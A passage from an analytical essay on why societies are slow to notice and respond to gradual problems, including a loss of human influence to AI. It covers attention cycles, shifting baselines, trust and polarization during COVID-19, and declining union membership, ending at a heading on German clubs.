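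However, doctors can check their results more easily than people in many other fields. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, and Norway has a national register of colonoscopies. A manager who reviews an AI system's hiring decisions can't find out how the rejected applicants would have performed, and an official who asks it to summarize 5,000 public comments may never learn that it left out an important one. The loop is more likely to go unnoticed in such work because nobody gets the results that would reveal a decline in skill.

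Bainbridge suggested that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, engineers should design it to use methods and a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A company that does this loses efficiency every day, while a competitor that doesn't may go years before an unnoticed error harms it.

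## Attention: why slow problems are neglected

A society with good statistics, reporters and experts still can't correct a problem if the people who could act on it are busy with something else. A legislature can hold a limited number of hearings in a year, and most voters follow politics in the time left over from work and family. Slow problems get little of this attention because on any given day something else is more urgent.

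### Inattention, ignorance and choice

Suppose a river town floods because its council never repaired a weakening levee. If nobody inspected the levee, the council didn't know about the danger. If an engineer's report sat unread for three years while the council dealt with a budget crisis, the cause was inattention. If the councillors read the report and spent the money on a school instead, they made a choice, which may have been reasonable.

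The remedies differ. An inspection would have helped in the first case and a fixed date on the agenda in the second. In the third, someone would have had to change the councillors' minds.

Opinion polls can miss the difference between caring about a problem and paying attention to it. An article in *Resources* describes how concern for the environment spread to large majorities of Americans in every social group, while most people's attention moved elsewhere. They agreed on the goal and left the methods to their elected representatives. This is a sensible way to divide the work, though representatives may do less when they think nobody is watching.

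### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention to most major domestic problems in the United States rises and falls in a regular sequence, even when the problems themselves have changed little. The cycle has five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
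3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices. Drivers who want clean air, for example, find out that their own cars cause much of the smog.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid an upsetting subject or get bored. By then, another problem is usually entering the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that the government created for it usually survive.

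Downs expected only some problems to follow this course, and those tend to meet three conditions. A minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The arrangements that cause the problem also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Finally, the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is. Americans paid attention to the causes of the urban riots of the 1960s while television showed the riots every night, but much less once the riots ended.

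Downs also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterward, which would make late attention less damaging. But this needn't be true of a problem that keeps growing. If people lose a little influence every year, they will have less in the year they notice than in any year before it.

### Bursts of attention that leave institutions behind

The main reply to pessimism about short attention is that even a brief burst of attention can have lasting effects. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe policymaking as a punctuated equilibrium. A policy stays nearly the same for years while a small circle of officials, specialists and interest groups manages it. Then a burst of attention brings in outsiders, who change it quickly. The public soon moves on, but the new law or agency remains. On this view, long neglect is normal,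 because no government can reconsider everything at once, and it doesn't mean a society has lost the ability to act.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea, which he had based on impressions rather than data. They recorded 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982, including new agencies, closures and replacements of existing organizations. In almost every policy area, changes clearly peaked in one decade, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. Replacements were common after a peak. In commerce, for example, they rose from 38 percent of changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

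Peters and Hogwood report that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it in the areas they could test. That figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because their first period covers less than seven years and their last more than twelve. Their counts show more activity per year after the peak in defense, international affairs and welfare, but less in transportation and housing. The Cold War would also have kept defense busy regardless of public attention. And a count of reorganizations doesn't measure whether the agencies achieved anything. Downs observed that the federal office created for the War on Poverty outlived the public's interest, but with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively.

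Bursts of attention only sometimes leave useful institutions behind. The reply also depends on something dramatic happening while there is still time to act, and a slow loss of influence might not produce such an event until late.

### Voters reward relief more than preparedness

Even when an event gets attention, voters may reward the wrong response. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for president in 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings between elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, which was mostly direct payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops. On average, they didn't respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters.

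Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 in a single election cycle. Yet a president should expect no extra votes for spending on preparedness, while spending the same amount on relief payments would help the president's party at the next election.

The title describes voters as myopic, but the paper also discusses other explanations. Voters may knowingly choose a check of their own over a flood wall they share with everyone else. They may not know the flood wall exists, since the news shows rescues more often than drainage work. The wall's benefit is also hard to see because nobody can observe the damage it prevented, and the president who funded it may have left office by the time the river rises.

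The estimate of how much voters reward relief spending could also be too high. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research that found political considerations motivated nearly half of federal relief payments. If presidents send money to places where they already expect to gain votes, some of those gains would have happened anyway.

Experience doesn't seem to teach people to value preparedness. Americans who live with frequent wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on it. Efforts to preserve society's capacity to respond have the same political disadvantage. If a program keeps doctors in practice and ten years later they catch an AI system's error, few voters will connect that to the program.

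### When the reduced state becomes normal

A hurricane is at least obvious when it arrives, but a slower change may never seem unusual, because people adjust their idea of what is normal as it happens.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995 as shifting baselines. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measured losses from there. The next generation did the same with smaller stocks, so the earlier losses were no longer counted. Fishers do this too. Old fishers in the Gulf of California had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young ones realized that large fish had once been common.

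Baselines can also shift within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of tweets about the weather in each county and week with the temperature that week and in earlier years. People tweeted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but once a cold season had been unusually cold for about five years in a row, the cold no longer produced extra tweets. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. The effect of unusual heat wore off even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

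People had stopped remarking on these temperatures but apparently still suffered from them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted, perhaps by buying better coats or air conditioners, by measuring the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. The same temperatures still made people's tweets more negative after five to ten years.

Moore and colleagues then applied this baseline to high-emissions climate projections. Although the United States would become much hotter over the century, 26 percent of years would seem cooler than expected.

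A similar adjustment could hide a loss of influence. Suppose the share of an industry's hiring decisions made by people falls by 2 percentage points a year. Someone who compares each year with five years earlier will see a drop of only 10 points, even after 30 years, when the total loss is 60 points.

The study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues note that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to. People who stop tweeting about a cold winter may still know that it is unusual. Climate scientists can also compare today's temperatures with a fixed record, however quickly the public adjusts. There is no such record of human influence over society, so a shifting baseline could mislead experts on disempowerment as well as the public.

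### Attention to AI in 2026

The effects of AI on people's influence seem to meet Downs's conditions. If AI first displaces workers in a few occupations, most people will lose little at the start. Many will benefit from cheaper services, and the companies selling AI will benefit a great deal. The gradual version of the problem also makes dull news, as when a loan officer approves whatever an AI system recommends.

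The AI incidents of July to September 2026 may have started the second stage of a cycle, but in early October it was too soon to tell. Downs expected interest to decline gradually, so a few quiet weeks after an alarming summer could be the start of that decline or just a pause.

A fair test would follow polls, news and legislation for at least a year. The best poll question would ask people to name the country's most important problem, because many people say they are worried about AI when a pollster brings it up. For news, AI's share of coverage would be more informative than the number of articles, because AI-generated sites can now publish any number of them. For legislation, funded agencies and enforceable rules would be better evidence than bills introduced, most of which never pass. If Downs is right, interest should fall after public debate turns to the cost of safeguards.

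People could also keep paying attention to AI but overlook this problem. A break-in by an AI system would draw attention to computer security, and a legislature might respond with strict security rules that don't affect who makes decisions in banks, courts or newsrooms. In a poll with questions only about "AI", this would show up as sustained attention.

### Whether disempowerment itself reduces attention

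None of this is second-order feedback yet, because people had short attention spans and adjusted to gradual losses long before AI. These fixed limits lower a society's starting capacity to correct the loss of influence, but they don't make that capacity fall further. Attention becomes part of a second-order loop only if disempowerment itself shortens people's attention or directs it away from the loss of influence, and this then allows further losses.

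The closest evidence for shorter attention is *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019), which examined the 50 most popular hashtags on Twitter in every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics became about as popular at their peak as before, but rose and fell faster. The same was true of phrases in books over 100 years, movie ticket sales over 40 years, Google searches and discussions on Reddit.

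Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. People imitate each other, so a new topic grows quickly, but then they get bored and move on to something newer. Speeding up the production and consumption of content alone reproduced the pattern in the data. If the model is right, AI could shorten attention to each topic further by making content cheaper to produce.

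These findings don't yet establish the loop. The data end in 2018, before generative AI became widespread, and mostly concern popular culture. Traffic to Wikipedia articles and citations of scientific papers showed little or no acceleration, so attention may be more stable when people look for knowledge. Attention to a political issue can also last longer than attention to any one hashtag, since a war can stay in the news for years under hundreds of them. A member of the team told the Bernstein Network, a German research network, that the data support claims only about collective attention and that the effect on individuals remains to be studied. More content doesn't by itself mean less human influence, because people could be making all of it.

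There is better evidence that the media direct attention, and with it the government's response. Healy and Malhotra cite research from India showing that politicians respond more aggressively to crises where the media are more active. They also cite a study of American school boards, which found that voters punished members for falling test scores only when news coverage had made education a prominent issue. Newspaper closures could therefore reduce attention as well as scrutiny. But establishing a feedback loop would also require evidence that people's loss of influence to AI causes closures or changes what the remaining outlets and platforms show.

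Disempowerment could also increase attention. Downs's first condition implies that interest fades because most people aren't suffering much. If AI harmed a majority, that condition would no longer hold, and attention might last. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, points out that Americans consistently name the economy in Gallup polls about the most important problems, while other issues come and go. Widespread job losses could therefore provoke a lasting response, which would be balancing feedback. The danger is greater if people lose influence while their incomes rise, as Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because a majority could then be disempowered without feeling harmed.

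## Trust and polarization as limits on a common response

Even when everyone knows about a problem, people may not act on it if they don't expect others to do their part. Suppose a drought leaves a town with half its usual water. Residents will let their lawns die if they believe the water company's figures and think their neighbors are saving water too. If they suspect that the company is lying, or that people across town are filling their swimming pools at night, many will keep watering, and the town may run dry.

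### Two kinds of trust and two kinds of polarization

Institutional trust is people's trust in organizations such as governments, courts and the police. In *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will live up to one's expectation of good behavior. Trust between people is separate from institutional trust, since someone can trust her neighbors but not her government, or the reverse. Surveys usually measure trust between people by asking whether most people can be trusted. Belonging to clubs and unions may help build it.

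Political polarization means people's opinions move further apart. Affective polarization means people dislike or distrust those on the other side, such as the other party's supporters. *Polarization and health-related behaviours and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a plan for a research review, notes that political polarization can exist without affective polarization. People may disagree about taxes, for example, and remain friends. Affective polarization is the greater obstacle to a common response, since people may reject a sensible measure just because the other side proposed it. It may also lead voters to excuse undemocratic behavior by their own leaders.

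### When distrust is justified

Trust differs from trustworthiness, which is whether an institution behaves well. The parents in Durán who expected nothing from the police were probably right. A publicity campaign that persuaded them otherwise would have raised their trust but left them worse informed.

Justified distrust can also lead institutions to fix their problems. Britain's statistics office hired more interviewers after its labor figures became too unreliable to publish. In the OECD's 2025 survey, only 28 percent of people who named corruption as one of their country's three biggest problems had high or moderately high trust in their national government, compared with 40 percent of all respondents. Some of the people who named corruption have presumably seen it, and a government that wants their trust back should deal with it.

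Trust can also fall while performance improves. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the government averaged 44 percent before 2008 and fell to 7 percent in 2012, during a depression that shrank GDP by a quarter. Unemployment has since fallen from a peak of 27 percent to 8.5 percent, and the state now processes new pensions much faster. Yet trust in the government fell from 32 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025, according to OECD surveys reported by ot.gr (2026). The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind improvements. Greeks may also know of failures that these indicators miss.

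A trust survey can't show which explanation is right without separate evidence of how well the government works. Too much trust can harm a society's capacity to respond as much as too little. A reliable agency's warnings are wasted if people ignore them, and people won't press for reform of an agency they still trust after it has stopped doing its job.

### Trust and COVID-19 infections across countries

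The COVID-19 pandemic tested trust in many countries at once. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied why infection rates differed so much among 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted the rates for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, income, population density and the seasonal pattern of respiratory disease, then compared the adjusted rates with 28 other measures, one at a time.

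Countries with more trust had fewer infections, but countries that scored well on indexes of pandemic preparedness did not. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 12.9 percent of the world's infections (95 percent uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8). Doing the same for trust between people might have prevented 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4).

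Bollyky and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to show cause. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and inequality. Because the researchers tested each measure separately, they can't tell how much of the difference came from trust rather than these other conditions. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, so in some countries a good response may have raised trust, rather than trust improving the response. The infection rates are estimates, and *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that the underlying data were more complete where people trusted health workers more.

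Some evidence suggests how trust could have helped. Among richer countries, which had better access to vaccines, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people. During Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, surveys found that people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines. Trust probably reduced infections, but the 40 percent figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast of what more trust would achieve.

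### Party differences in the United States

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because the people compared share a national government and health system. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places between late January and mid-July 2020. They compared US counties by Donald Trump's 2016 vote share. Democratic areas had more cases and issued stay-at-home orders earlier, so the researchers adjusted for local cases and deaths, public policies, population density and other differences.

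Even so, in the week of April 6, 2020, when Americans were staying home the most, people in strongly Republican counties (the 90th percentile of Republican vote share) made an estimated 11.5 percent more visits than people in strongly Democratic counties (the 10th percentile). By the week of May 11, the gap was 15.2 percent. There was no similar gap in the same months of 2019.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 Americans in early April. Democrats saw the pandemic as more severe than Republicans did. The researchers offered about half the participants money for accurate predictions of new cases, but this didn't narrow the gap, so people on both sides seem to have meant what they said.

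Differences in behavior can make sense when some people have more to lose by staying home. But if similar people behave differently only because they disagree about the danger, society loses more for the same amount of caution. Suppose the first outing someone gives up would have given them $1 worth of enjoyment, the second $2, and so on. Two people who each give up six outings lose $42 worth of enjoyment between them. If one gives up ten and the other gives up two, they still avoid 12 outings but lose $58 worth.

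The study can't show that party loyalty itself changed anyone's behavior, because Republican and Democratic counties may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Allcott and colleagues cite other research that comes closer to showing a causal effect, which found that people distanced less when they happened to be exposed to news sources that played down the virus. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, still found the partisan gap in February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying.

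Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked at individuals instead of counties. They linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They then calculated excess deaths, meaning how far deaths exceeded the number expected from the pattern of 2018 and 2019. The gap in the last column is adjusted for age and state:

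| Period | Republican excess | Democratic excess | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The gap appeared only after every adult could get a vaccine, and it was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated. This timing is the best evidence that vaccination decisions played a part. If Republicans had died at higher rates only because they were in worse health, the gap should have appeared in the first year too, unless later variants affected the two groups differently.

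But Wallace and colleagues didn't know who was vaccinated, and the gap between parties may reflect other differences, such as health insurance. The gap was mainly in Ohio and was small in Florida. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated a larger gap of 10.4 points after vaccines became available, so the estimate depends on the data and methods.

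Republican areas distanced less in 2020, yet Republican voters in these two states died at about the same rate as Democrats. One possible reason is that someone who goes out while infected can infect members of either party, whereas a vaccine mostly protects the person who gets it. If so, comparing death rates between parties would miss much of the harm from less distancing.

### A model of polarization under a shared threat

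People often rally together in a national crisis, but *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* found partisan differences in hand-washing and distancing in the United States as early as March 20 to 23, 2020. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, asked whether a group could become so divided that even a shared threat wouldn't reunite it. They simulated something like a small legislature:

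1. There are 100 agents, 50 in each party. Each has a position between −1 and 1 on each of ten issues. The positions start at random, so the parties don't yet disagree.
2. At each step, the simulation pairs one agent with another chosen at random from either party, and calculates the distance *D* between them.
3. If they are close, the first agent will probably move toward the other's positions. If they are far apart, it will probably move away from them.
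4. The simulation repeats this with new pairs until the positions settle or time runs out.

The distance combines party and issues:

$$D = \beta \times \text{party distance} + (1-\beta) \times \text{issue distance}$$

Party distance is 0 for members of the same party and 1 otherwise. Issue distance runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. The weight β is the strength of party identity. The chance of moving closer is:

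$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(D - (1-\alpha))}}$$

Here α is intolerance of disagreement. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and two agents have an issue distance of 0.2. If they belong to the same party, *D* is 0.1 and the first agent has a 98 percent chance of moving closer to the second. If they belong to different parties, the same issue distance gives a *D* of 0.6 and the chance drops to 27 percent. Each move away increases the distance between them, which makes the next move away more likely.

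Polarization can be hard to undo. In the model, when intolerance is low (0.1), polarization rises sharply once party identity passes a certain strength, but reversing it requires weakening party identity far below that level. At an intolerance of 0.3, the parties stay apart even if party identity drops to zero, because by then the agents disagree about enough issues to repel each other anyway. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

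Macy and colleagues model a shared threat as a new issue on which all agents agree at first. This agreement brings the agents closer, but their old disagreements also push them apart on the new issue. With α and β at 0.5, a threat that is important enough compared with the other issues nearly always reunites the agents, even when they are almost completely polarized, while a threat that matters too little almost never does.

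For threats of intermediate importance, the outcome depends on how polarized the agents already are. In the example that Macy and colleagues examine most closely, the agents have a 50% chance of reuniting when polarization, measured by how extreme their positions are, reaches 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, two runs with the same settings can end differently, so the model has no single level of polarization beyond which unity is impossible.

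The model can't show that any real country has such a tipping point or is near it. Macy and colleagues say they make no claims about its predictive accuracy and that it still needs testing against data. It leaves out voters, lobbyists and party leaders, and nobody knows what weight a real pandemic should have in the equation. Its results also rely on the assumption that agents move away from those they disagree with. Rensselaer, one of the universities involved, goes further than the paper in its announcement, *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, which describes research designed to predict when a group is nearing the point of no collective action.

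*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports tipping points and hysteresis in a separate model of group identity. This makes it more plausible that polarization can be hard to reverse, but agreement between two simulations doesn't show how easily a real society can recover.

### Where trust has held or risen

OECD surveys show several recoveries in trust, which suggests that falling trust does not always feed on itself. In the 18 member countries with data for all three surveys, the average share of people with high or moderately high trust in their national government fell from 43.2 percent in 2021 to 40.8 percent in 2023, then rose to 42.7 percent in 2025. In Iceland and South Korea, trust dropped sharply and then climbed above its 2021 level. Trust rose by 22 percentage points in Japan between 2021 and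 2025, and it also rose in Spain and Australia. It fell sharply in Greece, Chile and Slovakia after 2023, and in the Netherlands it fell in both 2023 and 2025.

People generally trust the police, courts, local governments and civil service more than they trust national governments. This trust could help a society carry out a response even when people dislike the politicians who ordered it.

The United States didn't take part. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026, and only 27 percent said they trusted the federal government (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*). That would put the country 31st out of 39.

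Four years is too short to reveal a slow decline. In most countries, the samples were also online and non-random, which makes them the most exposed to AI systems posing as people.

Trust would become part of a second-order loop only if losing influence made people less trusting. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that people who feel they have a say in what the government does are much more likely to trust it, but only 31 percent feel that way. If governments handed more decisions to AI and citizens felt less heard, trust might fall, and with it their willingness to support a remedy. But causation could also run the other way, since people who already trust a government may be readier to believe that it listens. Polarization could enter the loop through the news, because people without a local paper tend to read more partisan coverage. These steps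 are plausible, but the loop has not yet been observed.

### How a polarized country got vaccines in under a year

The United States' experience with COVID-19 vaccines suggests that a polarized society can still mount a common response. Americans began receiving the vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus.

Developing the vaccines took scientists, manufacturers, regulators, public money and tens of thousands of trial volunteers, but it could be done without most Americans agreeing about the pandemic. Vaccinating the country depended on tens of millions of people each deciding to get a shot. More than two years into that effort, over 50 million adults hadn't completed their first course, according to Wallace and colleagues, who stress that the reasons went beyond politics. Cooperation still didn't collapse, since roughly four out of five adults had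 completed it.

Polarization may therefore harm tasks that need mass cooperation more than those that an agency and a few companies can carry out. The results of Bollyky and colleagues partly fit this. Trust was associated with how many people caught the virus, which depends on everyone's behavior, but not with the share of infected people who died, which depends more on age and medical care. However, their measures of health-care capacity didn't predict the share who died either.

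The success in developing a vaccine is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is a single case in which companies stood to make a great deal of money and leaders of both parties wanted a vaccine. An agency's work can also become a partisan target, as it did when the president fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over a jobs report.

If the distinction holds, polarization should hinder some responses to a loss of human influence more than others. With a legal mandate and a few hundred experts, an agency could make banks report how many loan decisions AI systems make. Persuading millions of customers to pay more for a bank that keeps human loan officers would be much harder, because each would have to expect others to do the same. But a divided legislature would first have to create the AI agency and give it a mandate, whereas American drug regulators already had the power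 to approve vaccines when the pandemic began.

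## Organizations through which people act together

People who trust each other may still leave the hard work to someone else. The economist Mancur Olson explained this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a union wins a raise for a whole factory, every worker gets it, including those who never joined. Each worker can therefore gain by letting the others pay dues and campaign, but if too many do so, there will be no raise.

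Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has 1,000 workers and union dues are $600 a year. Each member's dues pay for enough bargaining to raise everyone's wages by $2 a year. If all 1,000 join, each pays $600 and earns an extra $2,000. But a worker deciding for herself gets only $2 for her $600, so she saves money by staying out, even if she is certain that all her colleagues will join. In general, if a contribution costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* people, the problem arises when

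$$b < c < nb$$

The group gains from each contribution, but the person who makes it loses.

Small groups find it easier to act together, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if someone does nothing. If a weaker regulation would save five companies $10 million each, they can easily split a lobbyist's fee, but the five million customers who would lose $10 each probably won't hire one. Olson thought that large groups usually need either compulsion or a benefit reserved for members. He underestimated people who march or donate out of conviction, but conviction is hard to rely on year after year.

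### What a standing organization adds

A standing organization has money, staff and a list of members before a crisis begins. When a company announces layoffs, a union can send an experienced negotiator who has read the contract. Its dues pay for a lawyer, and its members can vote on an offer. Workers without a union would first have to find each other and agree on who speaks for them, perhaps in the few weeks before the layoffs take effect.

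Benefits for members help keep these organizations going. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, union density is near or above 50 percent in only six member countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. In all but Norway, institutions affiliated with unions administer unemployment benefits, though only partly in Belgium. Private funds now offer unemployment insurance without union membership, which has reduced union density.

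### Crowds that can't bargain

Large numbers of people can mobilize without much organization. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that social media let protesters fill a square within days, without the months of preparation that earlier movements needed. That preparation had also taught people to make decisions together and settle disputes. During the 2013 protests over Gezi Park in Istanbul, huge crowds turned out but had no agreed way to choose who would negotiate with the government. Open letters have a similar limit. AI company employees could show that they agreed by signing one in 2026, but signing it didn't give them a way to call a strike or negotiate a compromise.

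The success rates of protest movements offer a rough test of this argument. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often (Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). Chenoweth's later figures, reported by Waging Nonviolence (2017), show that the average success rate of nonviolent campaigns was over 50 percent between 1940 and 2010, then dropped markedly from 2010 to 2016.

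Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, attributes the drop to cleverer governments and changes in the movements' structure and capabilities. Greater brutality doesn't seem to explain it. Governments carried out mass killings against 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 percent of violent ones, and such killings had become less frequent. Chenoweth suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic may even have helped the movements by forcing activists off the streets and back to building relationships, organizing locally and planning.

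This fits Tufekci's argument but doesn't settle it, because governments were learning during the same years. Some campaigns that began in those six years may also have needed longer to succeed. Nonviolent protest had become more popular, so groups with little chance of winning may have been trying it more often. The data cover only attempts to remove a government or free a territory, which is much harder than winning a new labor law.

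### Whether participation declined or changed form

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans had withdrawn from organized life since the 1960s. They joined fewer clubs and went to fewer meetings. Many still bowled, but far fewer did so in leagues. He concluded that this decline threatened American democracy.

Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy* (2003) focuses more on the kind of organization that disappeared. Large American federations once had local chapters that sent delegates to state and national meetings, and many brought together people from different classes. A shopkeeper could learn to run a meeting beside a banker and rise to state-level office in the federation. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted what became the GI Bill and used its local posts to campaign for it. From the 1960s, professionally run advocacy groups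 took over much of this work. Their staff may know more about legislation than the volunteers did, but most of their supporters only send money.

Critics replied that participation had changed form. The political scientist Everett Ladd pointed out that many parents who left the national Parent-Teacher Association had joined independent groups at their children's schools, which Putnam's membership figures did not include. These groups can repair a playground as well as a PTA chapter can, but they have no state or national body through which parents from a thousand schools could oppose a law. If Ladd was right about the numbers, Americans may have kept much of their ability to cooperate locally while losing some of their influence over government.

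### Union membership today

Unions have better membership figures than most clubs, and the long decline is clear:

| | Earlier density | Latest density |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 30% (1985) | 15% (2023/24) |
| United States | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% (2025) |
| United Kingdom | 32.4% (1995) | 22.4% (2025) |

The American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) and the British ones from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). Both rely on household surveys whose response rates have fallen, and the US figure for 2025 leaves out October because of the government shutdown. These problems make small annual changes doubtful, but they couldn't plausibly explain a fall by half over four decades.

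Employers have stayed organized. About 55 percent of private-sector employees in OECD countries work for firms that belong to an employers' association, down from 59 percent in the 1980s. Olson's argument about small groups would predict that employers stay organized, though some countries also require firms to join an association.

Union membership rates understate the reach of unions in some countries, because collective agreements can also cover workers who aren't members. In the OECD, these agreements cover about a third of employees, more than twice the share who belong to a union. Coverage has also fallen, from 47 percent in 1985.

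The latest annual figures are slightly better for unions. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-friendly American think tank, reports in *Union membership rose in 2025* that unions represented 16.5 million US workers, the most in 16 years. But employment also grew, so the share they represented rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 percent. In Britain, the share of workers who belong to a union rose by 0.4 percentage points in 2025, but members are getting older. The TUC, Britain's federation of unions, says that 37 percent are now 50 or older, up from 22 percent in 1995.

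American unions are weakest in some of the industries whose office work AI could take over. Union members make up 0.8 percent of workers in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. If AI displaces workers in these industries, it could do little to weaken unions there because so few workers belong to one, and those workers would start with little capacity to respond.

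### What happens to politics when unions lose money

Right-to-work laws make Olson's free-rider problem worse for unions. In a US state with such a law, workers can stop paying a union that still bargains for them and defends them in disputes. Supporters say nobody should have to fund an organization they might oppose. Opponents say the laws let people benefit from bargaining that others pay for.

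*From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) uses these laws to estimate how unions affect politics. Seven states adopted one between 1980 and 2016: Texas, Oklahoma, Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin and West Virginia. Like the research on newspaper closures and borrowing costs, the paper compares neighboring counties, using nearly 400 pairs on opposite sides of a state border.

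After a state passed the law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in its border counties fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the neighboring counties across the border, and turnout fell by about 2 points. Before the laws passed, the paired counties showed no sign of diverging politically.

The fall in turnout and the reason for it are more relevant to response capacity than the lower Democratic vote, which may only mean that voters preferred the other party. In national surveys, workers outside professional and managerial jobs became 11 percentage points less likely to say that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting. Professionals and managers, who are less likely to be eligible for a union, showed no clear change. This suggests that unions had been reaching people whom nobody else contacted.

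Lost revenue helps explain why unions did less political work. After Michigan passed its right-to-work law in 2012, the combined revenue of eight large unions there fell by nearly 10 percent, and seven of the eight cut their political spending. Union leaders in other states told researchers that they had shifted effort to keeping their members. In Wisconsin, a small local union spent months preparing for its first contract under the state's new labor law. It held rallies and protests, and persuaded workers of different ages to fight a pay scale that divided them. This may have strengthened the local, but it left members less time for elections.

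The turnout estimate is less certain than the vote estimate because it becomes smaller and much less precise when the researchers account for other conservative laws passed in the same period. The survey and spending results are also less certain because they compare whole states, which differ more than neighboring counties do. The study is a working paper, so its findings deserve less confidence than they would after peer review.

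### Whether the loss feeds on itself

These results suggest a loop in which a union that loses members has less money for politics, so politicians have less reason to protect it. They may then pass laws that reduce its funds and membership further. Walter Reuther, the head of the United Auto Workers, warned in 1970 that legislators could take away what a union had won by bargaining.

The evidence for the first half is good. Feigenbaum and colleagues also found that after right-to-work laws passed, state policy moved to the right and fewer people from working-class jobs served in state legislatures.

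It is much less certain that unions lose members when they lose political influence. Researchers disagree about whether right-to-work laws reduce membership, because states with weak unions are also more likely to adopt them. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite a study of close elections which found that electing a Democratic governor made no difference to unionization rates. If friendlier politicians don't help unions grow, unions may lose fewer members than their leaders fear when they lose political allies. However, governors can't change federal labor law, so the study may not capture the effect of losing the legal protection that matters most.

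Unions have also won some of these fights. Missouri's voters rejected a right-to-work law in 2018, and Michigan's legislature repealed its own in 2023. But the Supreme Court banned compulsory union fees for public employees in every state in 2018, and state legislatures can't undo that ruling.

Automation could start such a loop. Industrial robots lowered union density in western Europe by moving employment into jobs that are harder to organize, and AI might do the same. Nobody has yet traced the whole path from new machines to smaller unions, then to less protective laws and further losses.

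### German clubs and the Nazi Party

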